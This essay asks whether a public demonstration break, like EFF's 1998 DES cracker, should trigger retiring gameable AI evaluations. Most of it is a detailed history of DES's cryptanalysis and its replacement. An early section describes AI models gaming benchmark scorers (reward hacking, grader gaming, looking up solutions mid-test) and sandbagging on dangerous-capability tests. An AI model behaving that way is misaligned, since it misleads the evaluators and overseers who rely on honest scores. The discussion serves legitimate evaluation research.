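# Should a public demonstration break, like the 1998 DES cracker, trigger the retirement of gameable AI evaluations?

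## The question and the terms it needs

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a method for scrambling digital data that the US government adopted in 1977 to protect unclassified information. Cryptographers doubted it for two decades, mainly because its secret keys were too short. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties nonprofit, unveiled a purpose-built machine that had found a DES key in 56 hours. A new standard later replaced DES.

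Some tests of AI systems are arguably in the same position as DES before 1998. Specialists know that a system can score well on them without having the skill they are meant to measure, but people still quote the scores. The DES story suggests that users should retire such a test when somebody breaks it in public. Whether that is a good rule depends heavily on what "break", "retire" and "when" mean.

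### Ciphers, keys and brute force

A cipher is a procedure that uses a key, a secret value shared by sender and receiver, to turn readable text into unreadable text and back. The procedure doesn't need to be secret, and the government published DES in full, so all the protection depends on the key. A DES key is a string of 56 ones and zeros, so there are 2^56 possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion.

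An attacker who has a scrambled message and no better method can try one key after another until the message becomes readable. This is called a brute-force search. Given enough time it always works, on average after trying about half the possible keys, so the defence is to have too many keys to try. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys. DES's replacement requires at least 128 bits, which gives 2^72 times as many possible keys as DES.

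Because the arithmetic is simple, critics of DES could calculate long before anyone built a search machine what it would cost and how long it would need, using the price and speed of chips. Such a calculation is a theoretical attack, meaning an argument, not yet carried out in practice, that a cipher or test can fail. According to *The Current State of DES* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998), predictions from the late 1970s onward about the falling cost of such a machine had proved "dead-on".

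A demonstration break is a public, checkable defeat of the real cipher or test, at a stated cost. The 1998 DES cracker meets this definition because it broke real DES in an open contest with a prize and cost less than $250,000. EFF also published the complete design of the chips, boards and software so others could rebuild the machine and check the claim.

### A coding task and its scorer

An evaluation is any test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The *Tutorial* for Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divides an evaluation into a dataset of tasks, a solver that produces answers, and a scorer that grades them. The scorer can be a short program that looks for a specific string, or a multiple-choice answer key. When text matching is too crude, another AI model can grade the answers, and some evaluations still use people. A benchmark is an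 evaluation that people use to compare systems, with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule.

One task from the benchmark SWE-bench illustrates most of what follows. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collects 2,294 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts with an issue, a message in which a user reports a fault or requests a feature. In this task's issue, a user of the algebra library SymPy reports that the function kernS crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces it as an example of a well-made task.

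The model receives the text of the issue and the project's whole codebase, and must return a patch, a set of edits to the code, without access to the tests. The scorer applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the faulty code and should pass once the fault is fixed; for kernS, the test checks that the function returns the right expression. The second group already passed and should keep passing, which catches patches that break something else. A task counts as resolved if every test passes, and a model's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

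Automation makes this practical. The projects in SWE-bench average 438,000 lines of code, and the original human fix changes about 33 of them. Nobody wants to read thousands of patches against codebases of that size, so the tests stand in for the judgement of an experienced programmer. A passing test is good evidence, but not proof, that the fault is gone.

A safety evaluation is a test whose result people use to judge whether a system is dangerous or can be trusted. The label depends on how the result is used, so the same test can be a safety evaluation in one setting and not in another. OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several measures in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks. In that framework, the ability to finish software tasks alone was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. A customer choosing between coding assistants worries mostly about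 scores that are too high, but someone judging how dangerous a model might be has at least as much reason to worry about scores that are too low. In 2024, OpenAI complained that faulty tasks in the original SWE-bench made models look less capable than they were.

### Gameable, contaminated, saturated

An evaluation is gameable if a system can score well on it without having the ability or property its makers want to measure. In the running example, a gaming patch would leave kernS as broken as before and still pass the scorer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, call this kind of behaviour reward hacking, in which an agent maximises its score without performing the intended task.

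Hamin and Edelman give a US government definition in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how its makers implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. They distinguish "grader gaming", where the model exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring, from "solution contamination", where it finds the answer, for instance in a later version of the same code online. According to NIST's background page on the subject, the test is whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent. The model's motives don't matter under this definition, since a model that innocently misreads the task spoils the measurement as much as one that tries to fool the scorer.

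A "good" score is whichever score the interested party wants. On a test for dangerous abilities, that is usually a low one, and the way to game such a test is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes a version in which the developer understates a model's capability, perhaps to avoid safety regulation.

Second, "gameable" describes the test, and we can infer little from it about any particular score. Hamin and Edelman searched their centre's records of past runs on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks, and found successes due to grader gaming in 0.2% of the logs and successes due to looked-up solutions in 0.1%. Both figures are lower bounds, but they make it plausible that a test can have a serious vulnerability while most of its scores are honest. Similarly, most DES messages presumably went unread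 in the years when a well-funded attacker could have read them.

Contamination, a different problem, is the presence of an evaluation's tasks or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially exposed because its issues and their fixes are on public websites that developers use for training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares contamination to showing students the problems and solutions before an exam. Suppose a model was trained on the human fix for kernS and now reproduces it. The patch does repair the function, so the scorer is right to pass it. The mistake is to infer from this success that the model could fix a bug that wasn't in its training data.

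It's better to keep contamination separate from gameability because the two call for different remedies, even though a contaminated model also gets a good score without the general skill. New tasks written after the model's training solve contamination, but they don't fix a scorer that passes bad patches, since the same trick will usually work on the new tasks. The two problems also occur independently. Wang and colleagues built working exploits against benchmarks without relying on contamination. Hamin and Edelman's "solution contamination" happens while the test is running, so by this division it is a form of gaming, despite its name.

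An evaluation is saturated when the top systems score so alike that it no longer tells them apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure this by checking whether the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark is larger than the noise expected from a test of that size. They call a benchmark fully saturated only if the top scores are also close to its apparent ceiling. If the scores are bunched well below the ceiling, they call this stagnation, which better models may still end.

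A benchmark can be saturated without being flawed. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark was valid to begin with, saturation can simply mean that AI systems have solved the task. If every leading model really did fix nearly every bug in SWE-bench, the benchmark would no longer be much use for ranking them, even though nobody had broken it.

In practice, these problems interact. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that contamination speeds up saturation because easy items are the most likely to appear word for word in training data, and once models have seen them, only the hard items still provide much information about which model is better. The checks for these problems are still separate. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting on evaluations, has separate controls for contamination, gameability and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that someone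 is testing it), and deals with saturation at the pilot stage. A public demonstration break like the 1998 DES cracker is mainly evidence about gameability.

### Retirement, repair and succession

Retiring a standard or an evaluation means no longer accepting it for new use, either at once or in stages. Files already encrypted with DES stay encrypted with it, and old benchmark scores stay in old papers. But developers stop building new products on the cipher or using the score to justify launching new models.

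A break can lead to a repair or a successor as well as to retirement. A repair is a change that keeps the old design in use, such as Triple DES, which runs DES three times with more key material. A successor is a newly designed standard or evaluation that replaces the old one, as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) replaced DES.

A benchmark can also be either repaired or replaced by a successor. SWE-bench Verified was a repair, because it kept the original form of the task and method of scoring. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the original tasks and kept 500 that passed. The repair was mainly meant to fix vague issue descriptions and tests that rejected correct patches, not to prevent gaming. A benchmark with newly written tasks and a different way of grading them would be a successor.

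The analogy with DES needs care here, because knowing that somebody broke a benchmark isn't enough to tell whether the flaw is fundamental. The 56-bit key is part of DES's design, and making it longer means building something else around the cipher. A flaw in a benchmark's scorer might be just as fundamental, or it might be a bug that a competent engineer can fix in an afternoon.

### Two rules in one sentence

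A trigger is the event or measurement that a rule specifies as the occasion for retiring an evaluation. In the rule "Retire a gameable evaluation when somebody breaks it in public", the trigger is the public break, but the rule can be read in two ways. It could mean that a break is sufficient for retirement, so that any gameable evaluation is retired once somebody has broken it, or that a break is necessary, so that none is retired until somebody has broken it. Supporters of the proposal may well have only one of these readings in mind.

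A hypothetical case shows the difference between a gameable evaluation and one that has been publicly broken. Suppose a city government chooses its coding assistant each year with a benchmark of 200 bug-fixing tasks. In March, one of its engineers reads the scorer's code and writes a memo explaining how a patch could pass without fixing anything. Nobody tries it. In October, an outsider publishes a program that scores 200 out of 200, repairs no bugs, and costs $40 to run. Anyone can download it and confirm the result.

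The head of purchasing drops the benchmark that week. When asked about March, she says she should have dropped it then, because the memo was correct and she didn't need to wait for a stranger to prove it. She considers a public break a sufficient condition for dropping the benchmark but not a necessary one, and those two views are consistent.

Her deputy, by contrast, treats a break as necessary but not sufficient for retiring a benchmark. He thinks memos of this kind are often wrong and switching benchmarks is expensive, so he would never retire one before a break. Even after a break, he would first try to repair the scorer. A third official could treat a break as both necessary and sufficient, and a fourth could treat it as neither and go by, say, the benchmark's age.

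The two rules also fail in different ways. If a break is sufficient for retirement, the people in charge may throw out a test that was easy to repair. Making a break necessary would oblige them to keep the test between March and October, despite having good reason to distrust it. They would have to wait until somebody with the money and skill attacked the test and published the result. A strict version of the second rule, covering every ground for retirement, would have kept OpenAI from dropping SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, since OpenAI's reasons were contamination and tests that rejected correct patches.

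The history of DES isn't enough to decide between the two readings, because DES was publicly broken and then went out of use, as would happen under either rule. The cryptographers who had wanted longer keys since the 1970s were, in effect, rejecting the version that makes a public break necessary, since they saw no reason to wait for a machine that could break DES.

### Whether it works and whether it should be the rule

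The question can also be read as factual or normative. The factual question is whether a demonstration break speeds migration, meaning that people leave the broken standard or evaluation sooner than they otherwise would have. Dates alone aren't enough to answer this, because if a replacement was already on the way, users might have moved at the same pace without a demonstration. The normative question is whether a demonstration break should be the standard trigger for retirement. Answering it means weighing the harm from continued use of a bad test against the burden of switching, and comparing a demonstration break with the other available triggers.

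Answering the factual question does not settle the normative one. Demonstrations might be very effective at getting people to act, but waiting for them would still be a poor rule if it left bad tests in use for years. They might also have little effect on ordinary users but still give a standards body a clear, checkable point at which to act, which has some value when experts would otherwise keep arguing.

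EFF's July 1998 announcement contains both kinds of claim. John Gilmore, who led the project, predicted that products offering only DES "will no longer sell" now that the public knew. That is a factual claim that sales records could disprove. The cryptographer Matt Blaze said the news "should dissuade anyone from using DES", which sounds more like advice. Blaze also observed that people were still designing new systems around DES, years after cryptographers understood that its keys were much too small.

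## How DES went from doubted to cracked, 1977 to 1999

Criticism of the 56-bit key began slightly before DES became a standard. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie read the government's draft in March 1975 and estimated that a $650 million machine could find a key in a week. In his *Foreword* to EFF's book about its DES cracker, Diffie (1998) recalls that he took the idea to his colleague Martin Hellman and that they lowered the estimate to a $20 million machine that could find a key in a day. They published this estimate in 1977 in *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard*.

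### The price of a machine on paper

The 1977 design called for a million purpose-built chips, each testing one key per microsecond. *Standing the Test of Time* (Landau, 2000), a history of the cipher for mathematicians, gives the same cost and time. Together, the chips would test a trillion keys a second, enough to try all 2^56 keys in 20 hours and find the right one in ten hours on average. The attacker needs only one 8-byte block of text in both its readable and its scrambled form. Each chip scrambles the readable block under one key after another until the output matches the scrambled block.

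The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which ran the DES project and later became NIST, had already asked 20 outside experts to design a key-search machine at a workshop in August 1976. *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (Meissner, 1976) records their estimate that a machine for a one-day search would cost several tens of millions of dollars and that none would be working before 1990. The chips would have to be dense, fast, cheap and low in power, and the experts thought combining all of that in one product would take years of development.

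A second workshop, in September, discussed the $20 million figure. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) lists the replies, including an estimate that the machine would cost at least $72 million. One participant put it at $200 million and said that nobody would ever build it. Some claimed that the price would fall tenfold every five years, but the general response was that 56 bits would still be enough for money transfers and company secrets. The meeting concluded that the key was adequate "at present" for business.

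These estimates are at most a factor of ten apart, and even the highest was within reach of a large government. NBS and its critics disagreed more deeply about how long the standard had to last. NBS told the critics it would review DES every five years. According to NIST's later history, *Data Encryption Standard*, the critics replied that encrypted data would stay sensitive for longer than that, and that DES would be very hard to change once it was widely used.

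### Two attacks that needed too much text

For the next decade or so, nobody found a better method than trying every key. Then researchers found two, both of which exploit small irregularities inside the cipher. DES scrambles text in 64-bit blocks over 16 rounds. In each round the data pass through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, which each turn 6 bits into 4 and together supply most of the cipher's complexity.

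In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir introduced differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the cipher encrypt many pairs of texts that differ in a chosen way, and studies how the outputs differ. In an ideal S-box, each of the 16 possible output differences would turn up about 4 times in 64. In one real case that Landau works through, two turn up 12 times and three never do. Biham and Shamir chained such imbalances through 13 rounds, then counted which key bits best explained the pairs they saw. The attack needs about 2^47 texts, or 140 trillion.

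Mitsuru Matsui's linear cryptanalysis followed in 1993. Matsui looked for sums of input and output bits that agree slightly more or less than half the time. In one S-box, for example, a certain input bit matches the sum of the four output bits in 12 of 64 cases, where chance would give 32. Tracing such a bias through the cipher reveals a little about the key. The bias shrinks over more rounds, and the number of texts the attacker needs grows with the inverse square of the bias. An attack on full DES needs about 2^43 texts, or 9 trillion.

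Both numbers are far below 2^56, so both attacks beat brute force in the usual mathematical sense. They were still little use to an eavesdropper because the texts have to come from the victim. Matsui's attack needs known plaintext, meaning scrambled messages whose readable versions the attacker also has. Diffie and Hellman explain in *Privacy and Authentication* (1979) that an attacker can often get some, since business forms and computer programs have rigid, predictable formats. But the attack needs 2^43 blocks of 8 bytes, or about 70 terabytes, all scrambled with the same key. A 10-megabit line running day and night would take 21 months to carry that much. The Biham-Shamir attack needs 16 times as much, and it needs chosen plaintext, meaning the attacker must get the victim to encrypt texts the attacker has chosen.

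A brute-force attack on DES needs one block and about 2^55 trials on average. The attacker runs the trials on their own equipment, where the victim can't see them, and the trials get cheaper every year without any new ideas. Landau attributes the fall of DES to "faster, cheaper chips."

Landau reports that in 1994, four years before EFF's crack, linear cryptanalysis broke a DES message in fifty days on a network of twelve workstations, which was fairly ordinary hardware. Landau still calls both mathematical attacks "largely theoretical", because an experimenter can generate trillions of matching plaintexts and ciphertexts, but an eavesdropper usually can't collect that many. A successful attack therefore shows that users are in danger only if its conditions resemble theirs.

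The two attacks also cleared up some critics' old suspicion that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, had weakened the S-boxes while reviewing the design. After 1990, Don Coppersmith, an IBM researcher who had worked on DES, published the design criteria, and IBM said that the resistance to differential cryptanalysis was deliberate. Almost every variation on DES that Biham and Shamir tried was weaker than the original. As far as anyone can tell, the NSA had not weakened the S-boxes, though the critics were right that the key was too short.

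### Wiener's machine

Estimates made on paper in the 1980s and early 1990s varied a lot, partly because they relied on guesses about future chips. Michael Wiener, a cryptographer at Bell-Northern Research in Canada, tried to end the guessing in *Efficient DES Key Search* (1993). He specified a chip down to its individual logic gates, using a manufacturing process that was already mature, and priced it at $10.50.

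Wiener's chip gave each of DES's 16 rounds its own circuitry and passed keys through them like an assembly line. It worked on 16 keys at once and finished testing one at every tick of a 50-megahertz clock. A $1 million machine would hold 57,600 chips and find a key in 3.5 hours on average. Development would add about $500,000 and take three people ten months. The design was 60 times faster than one earlier estimate of what a $1 million machine could do in 1995. Diffie's account includes the provocative aside that the budget could be hidden inside that of a single director at Wiener's company.

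Wiener had no plans to build it, but he recommended that many users switch to Triple DES, calling this a "fairly painless" way to improve security.

Compared with Wiener's design, the older forecasts look less exact than Bruce Schneier's later "dead-on" suggests. In 1981, Robert Jueneman predicted that by 1985 a half-million-dollar machine would find a key every hour. Wiener's 1993 machine would have needed seven hours for the same money. If prices had fallen tenfold every five years, as claimed, the $20 million machine would have cost $2,000 by 1997. By Wiener's figures for that year, the parts for a machine of that speed would still have cost around $60,000. The forecasters were right that breaking DES would get much cheaper, which was what mattered to users over 20 years, but anyone who had planned a retirement date around one of these numbers could easily have been off by a decade.

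### The contests

In January 1997, at its own trade show, the encryption company RSA Data Security offered $10,000 to the first person to decrypt a message scrambled with DES. It repeated the contest three times in the next two years.

| Contest won | Machines | Time | Share of keys searched | Keys per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1997 | Volunteers' computers, 78,000 over the whole run | 96 days | about 25% | about 7 billion at the end |
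| February 1998 | Volunteers' computers | 39 days | about 85% | 34 billion at peak |
| July 1998 | EFF's machine | 56 hours | 24.8% | 89 billion on average |
| January 1999 | EFF's machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | 22 hours 15 minutes | about 27%, if the speed was constant | 245 billion at the end |

The volunteers installed a program that tested keys whenever their computers were idle, and a coordinator divided the key space among them over the internet. Diffie points out that comparing the times of the two wins understates the improvement, because the first team was lucky and the second was not. The second group covered about eight times as much of the key space per day.

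RSA had a commercial interest in the result because it sold encryption software that included ciphers with longer keys than DES. The text it hid in the July 1998 challenge read "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys", which is close to an advertisement. This interest helps explain why RSA offered a prize for breaking DES in particular, and why it kept offering the prize after the first success. The breaks were still real, since anybody could try the winning key on the published message.

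In *Efficient DES Key Search: An Update*, printed in RSA's newsletter, Wiener (1997) warned that people might wrongly conclude from the first contest that a huge distributed effort was about the best an attacker could do. DES is slow in software but fast in hardware. Wiener calculated that 21 up-to-date custom chips would match the entire volunteer network, and that $1 million worth of them would find a key in about 35 minutes.

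### What officials told Congress

US officials drew roughly the conclusion that Wiener feared. On 26 June 1997, days after the first contest ended, FBI director Louis Freeh and NSA deputy director William Crowell testified at a closed hearing of a House committee. EFF's *Overview*, the opening chapter of its book, reprints parts of the censored transcript. Freeh said the FBI had neither the technology nor the "brute force capability" to read DES-encrypted messages quickly enough to be useful. Crowell said breaking one message had taken 78,000 computers 96 days, and he doubted that this showed DES to be very weak.

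The hearing was about a bill to lift export controls on encryption. The government allowed companies to export DES, but only if they agreed to build in "key recovery", a way for officials to obtain the keys. If DES was strong, companies and their customers gave up less by continuing to use it. According to EFF, after the testimony the committee replaced the bill with a text meant to do the opposite.

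Some of the figures don't hold up when checked. Crowell said that the volunteers would have needed 7,000 years to find a 64-bit key. A 64-bit key has 256 times as many possible values as the 56-bit key they found in 96 days, so the search would have taken about 67 years. Freeh asked how long a $3 million Cray supercomputer would take to decrypt one message, and Crowell again answered 7,000 years for 64 bits. Wiener's 1993 paper gives an average of 3.7 days for a $10 million machine searching 64-bit keys, so $3 million worth of chips would have taken about twelve days on average.

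Robert Litt, a senior Justice Department official, told a Senate subcommittee in March 1998 that one DES message had occupied 14,000 Pentium-level computers for four months and that the FBI had no such resources. Roughly 14,000 of the volunteers' machines were active on a busy day, while Crowell's figure of 78,000 includes every machine that ever took part. Litt was still using the example on 8 June, five weeks before EFF's machine won (Schneier, 1998, *The 1998 Crypto Year-in-Review*).

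EFF's explanation, that these officials were "either lying or incompetent", goes further than its evidence. EFF allows that some of the testimony may have been literally true, since the FBI may not have owned a DES cracker. The public transcript also doesn't show what the witnesses knew about custom chips. But the officials' estimates all assumed general-purpose computers, and a detailed design for a much better machine had been public for almost four years when Freeh and Crowell spoke.

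EFF said it built the machine to counter these claims. In *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998), EFF complained that Wiener's paper "did not propel this issue into the public debate". In the book, EFF added that many people won't believe a truth until they see it with their own eyes.

### How the machine worked

EFF started work in 1997 and first considered reprogrammable chips, which are slower than custom ones but need no expensive design work. It then met Paul Kocher of Cryptography Research, who knew hardware designers able to make custom chips cheaply in batches of a few thousand. Fewer than ten people worked on the project, all part time, and it took about eighteen months.

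An ordinary PC ran the search, giving each chip a range of keys and checking on it occasionally. Each chip contained 24 search units, and each unit could test 2.5 million keys a second. Wiener's pipelined chip, designed five years earlier, would have tested 50 million keys a second, almost as many as a whole EFF chip, so EFF hadn't made a great technical leap. Kocher's team got its speed by copying a simple circuit thousands of times.

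A search unit holds one key and two 8-byte blocks of the encrypted message. It decrypts the first block with the key and checks each resulting byte against a table that lists which of the 256 possible values are plausible in real text. For an email, the table might allow 69 values: letters, digits, the space and some punctuation. If any byte is implausible, the unit rejects the key and adds 1 to it to get the next one. Otherwise, it goes on to the second block.

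A wrong key produces bytes that look random, so each byte has roughly a one in four chance of being among the 69. All eight pass by accident about once in 65,536 keys, which would leave about a trillion false alarms over the full key space. The same test on the second block cuts these by another factor of 65,536, to about 17 million. The PC can check that many with stricter software, so the chips only have to throw out nearly all the wrong keys.

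This filter made the machine more useful against real traffic than a design that needs a known block of text. Diffie and Hellman had described the general idea in the 1970s. Schneier gave the EFF team encrypted test files from Microsoft Word, Excel and the mail program Eudora. The team knew only which program had made each file, and the machine found the keys.

The DES cracker also solved a puzzle that Matt Blaze had set in June 1997, which asked for a key that turns one repeated byte into another repeated byte. A contest sponsor knows the answer to its own contest and could in principle leak it, but Blaze did not know of any such key himself, so nobody could have leaked the answer to his puzzle.

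### The arithmetic of 56 hours

At 90 billion keys a second, the machine takes about 800,000 seconds (72 quadrillion divided by 90 billion), or a little over nine days, to try every key. The average search takes half as long, about 4.5 days.

The winning search began at 9:00 Pacific time on Monday 13 July 1998 and ended about 56 hours later, at 17:03 on Wednesday. At an average of 88.8 billion keys a second, that is enough time to test 17.9 quadrillion keys, or 24.8% of the total. The team was somewhat lucky, since one search in four should finish that early. The well-known 56-hour figure is just over half the typical search time of 4.5 days, which is the better number for judging the risk to a DES user.

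Even 4.5 days was slightly optimistic for this machine. EFF says that defects in the first batch of chips made it up to three times slower on some problems. Sources disagree on the number of chips because the book, which gives 1,536, went to press before the team had assembled the whole machine. Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed*, a page by the builders, describes 27 boards and over 1,800 chips, with more than 37,000 search units active when the machine found the key.

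### What the money covered

NIST's history gives the DES cracker's cost as about $130,000, which in EFF's budget covers only the materials (chips, boards, cabinets, power supplies, cooling and the PC). Design, assembly and testing took another $80,000, for a total budget of $210,000. Schneier's figure of $220,000 is presumably an estimate of the same total. The "less than $250,000" in EFF's announcement is an upper limit on the project's final cost. None of these figures includes the control software, which volunteers wrote in a few weeks.

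A figure of $50,000 for each further machine also circulated briefly. Nine days after the win, Gilmore (1998) corrected it in *Re: DES Applicability Statement for Historic Status*, a message to a cryptography mailing list. He called the figure a colleague's mistake and said a second machine of similar speed would cost about as much as the first, unless somebody ordered enough to justify mass production. The builders' page attributes most of the expenses to one-time research and design, which is hard to reconcile with EFF's budget or Gilmore's message.

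EFF's machine was poor value compared with designs that existed only on paper. Going by Wiener's 1997 figures, $130,000 of well-designed hardware would find a key in about four and a half hours, compared with four and a half days for EFF's. The demonstration therefore gave only a loose upper limit on an attacker's costs. A customer who read the 1998 news as "DES costs a quarter of a million dollars to break" would have underestimated a well-funded opponent, who could pay for a better design and spread its cost over many keys.

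### A machine that an attacker could hide

The volunteers had already completed two DES searches, but they hadn't shown that a spy or a criminal could do the same. Their method needed tens of thousands of strangers to run the software, and all of them could find out that a search was under way. In Diffie's view, borrowed computers are fine for winning contests, but real codebreaking needs hardware "you can protect from unwanted scrutiny". EFF's machine, by contrast, fitted into six old computer cabinets and belonged to one organisation.

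Officials had relied on this gap in their testimony, treating the size of the volunteer effort as a measure of how hard DES was to break. That argument no longer worked after July 1998. EFF also guessed that the NSA was on its fourth or fifth generation of such machines. It had no direct evidence, but the guess is reasonable given the agency's budget and mission.

A correct key proves little more than that somebody found it. Outsiders would still have had to take EFF's word for how its machine worked and what it cost, which is the main reason EFF published the full design in *Cracking DES* for other teams to check and improve on. EFF explained at the time that the book appeared only on paper because US export controls potentially made it a crime to put such material on the internet. Volunteers later scanned it.

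EFF expected publication to lead more small countries and some criminal organisations to make or buy DES crackers. But it judged that large countries already had them and that the people under surveillance were the ones who needed to know.

### Reactions and the last contest

Diffie, Schneier and Blaze all praised the machine in EFF's announcement, though each had some connection to the project. Diffie had written the foreword, Schneier had supplied the test problems and Blaze had set the puzzle. They disagreed slightly about what was new. Diffie said that "the game changes forever" and stressed secrecy. Blaze said the machine removed any ambiguity about whether attackers with "relatively modest resources" could break DES. Schneier said cryptographers had known for years that someone could build a DES cracker, and that the news was how cheap and easy it was.

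By December, Schneier had shifted his emphasis, writing that the real news was how long the government had denied that such machines were possible. In Dr. Dobb's Journal, he described the technology as "old, boring" and the design as interesting only because it was so straightforward. On this view, the demonstration's audience was non-specialists, since it taught specialists almost nothing about the cipher.

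Diffie doubted that this audience would act quickly. He wrote in the foreword that "cryptosystems have nine lives" and predicted that the huge investment in DES equipment would keep the cipher in use for decades, whatever anyone proved about it.

The final contest opened in January 1999. EFF combined its machine with nearly 100,000 PCs from distributed.net, the volunteer group that had won in February 1998. EFF's *Cracking DES* page says the two groups were testing 245 billion keys a second when they found the key, after 22 hours and 15 minutes. If EFF's machine ran at its July 1998 speed, it tested more than a third of the keys. The hidden message was an invitation to the second conference, in Rome, on the cipher that would replace DES.

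## What the DES cracker changed and what was already under way

EFF's machine found its key in July 1998, and the US government had a new cipher by the end of 2001. The dates mostly rule out the crack as the cause of the replacement, because NIST began planning the new cipher in 1996 and, a month before the crack, had already received the design it eventually chose. The crack had more influence on NIST's advice about using DES in the meantime, but that effect is hard to measure because NIST was due to review DES in December 1998 anyway.

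### Five-year reviews and a failed replacement

DES was a Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS), one of the computing standards that NIST writes for federal agencies. About every five years, NIST had to decide whether to reaffirm, revise or withdraw it. Miles Smid, who led the project that replaced DES, recalls in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2021) that organisations with a lot of DES equipment tended to support keeping the standard unless somebody could clearly identify a major weakness. NIST reaffirmed DES in 1983, 1987 and 1993.

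With its 1993 decision, NIST warned that DES would be over twenty years old at the next review, in 1998, and that it might then propose replacing it with a stronger cipher. According to NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard announcement*, staff had started thinking about a replacement in the early 1990s, but serious planning began only in 1996. In 1995, NIST still described DES as adequate for its intended unclassified uses.

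In April 1993 the government announced the Clipper chip, which combined a classified cipher called SKIPJACK with a system that let officials recover the key if they had a court order. Smid thinks some officials may have expected it to replace DES. But academics distrusted a cipher they couldn't examine, manufacturers doubted foreigners would buy it, and demand stayed low. That left NIST with an ageing cipher and no successor, which was reason enough to start on a new one.

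### The successor came first

NIST made the AES project public on 2 January 1997 in *Announcing Development of a Federal Information Processing Standard for Advanced Encryption Standard* (1997). An official had signed the notice on 16 December 1996, before RSA offered its first prize for breaking DES. NIST cited the 1993 warning as background and mentioned no attack. It said DES would remain strong enough for many applications and that moving to a new standard would take several years.

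The influence on AES came from the old, written criticism of DES's short key. Smid writes that suspicion of the key size "never went away" and that NIST didn't want to repeat the argument. One of NIST's draft requirements therefore let users lengthen the key as needed. In April 1997, two months before anyone publicly found a DES key, a workshop of 73 people at NIST discussed the requirements and favoured mandatory key sizes of 128 and 256 bits.

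NIST formally called for ciphers in September 1997, in *Announcing Request for Candidate Algorithm Nominations for the Advanced Encryption Standard* (1997), with a deadline of 15 June 1998. It received 21 submissions, of which 15 were complete. NIST eventually chose one of these, Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. EFF's winning search began four weeks after the submission deadline.

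There is little sign that the crack sped up the competition. Under the 1997 plan, NIST would hold a second conference about six months after the first and then allow six to nine months for studying the finalists. The conferences took place in August 1998 and March 1999, seven months apart. NIST named five finalists in August 1999 and took comments on them until May 2000, which used the full nine months. In October 1999, Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues wrote in *Status Report on the First Round of the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* that they expected a finished standard by the summer of 2001. NIST announced the standard's approval on 6 December 2001, so the project ran slightly late even by that later estimate.

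One reason not to rush the replacement for DES was that nobody can prove a cipher secure. Confidence comes from skilled people trying and failing to break it, which takes time. The first round revealed fairly serious weaknesses in five of the fifteen candidates, and NIST confirmed some of the attacks itself.

### How Triple DES works

While AES was in development, users who wanted something stronger than DES could use Triple DES, which uses DES to encrypt each block of text with one key, decrypt it with a second and encrypt it again with a third. Decrypting with the wrong key scrambles the text further, so the middle step also adds protection. A two-key version uses the same key for the first and last steps.

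An attacker can break two rounds of DES with about 2^57 DES operations, only twice the work of searching all the single DES keys, even though the two keys have 112 bits between them. An attacker who has one block in both readable and scrambled form can encrypt the readable block under every possible first key, decrypt the scrambled block under every possible second key, and look for results that match. This requires a huge amount of storage. With three keys, one side of the search has to cover two keys at once, which raises the work to about 2^112 operations.

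This is why Smid puts the strength of the three-key version at about 112 bits, although its keys contain 168. He puts the two-key version at about 80 bits. If EFF's machine could carry out the three-key attack at its usual speed, it would need about 1.8 quadrillion years to complete 2^112 operations, compared with nine days to try every key in single DES.

The decryption step in the middle also makes the scheme compatible with older equipment. If the user sets all three keys to the same value, the second step cancels the first, leaving ordinary DES. A bank could therefore buy Triple DES equipment, use it to communicate with partners who still had only DES, and switch to different keys when those partners upgraded.

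According to NIST's history of the standard, staff at the bureau and Walter Tuchman of IBM, the main designer of DES, knew in the 1970s that they could extend the key by running the cipher three times. They didn't stress this when they answered critics of the 56-bit key.

By 1998 the banking industry had also nearly finished standardizing Triple DES. X9, a committee that writes technical standards for American financial services, was preparing a national standard called ANSI X9.52 with NIST's help. It was still a draft in September 1998. By January 1999, NIST was citing it as an American National Standard and could adopt it by reference instead of writing its own.

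NIST had also considered making Triple DES the permanent successor to DES. Smid writes that it would probably have sufficed for some years, but that NIST wasn't sure how people would feel about a cipher whose "basic engine" an attacker could break by trying every key, and that extending the life of DES would not have shown much leadership. Landau writes in *Communications Security for the Twenty-first Century* that Triple DES was also too slow in software for uses such as digital video, and that its 64-bit blocks would be vulnerable at the data rates people expected in the next century. Since the banking committee was already standardising Triple DES, NIST could endorse that work and spend its own money on something better.

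### NIST's two reactions

After the volunteers found the first DES key in June 1997, NIST told federal agencies that DES, "properly used", was still adequate for many applications. Agencies that needed more security could use Triple DES. The second volunteer search succeeded in February 1998, but this advice apparently did not change.

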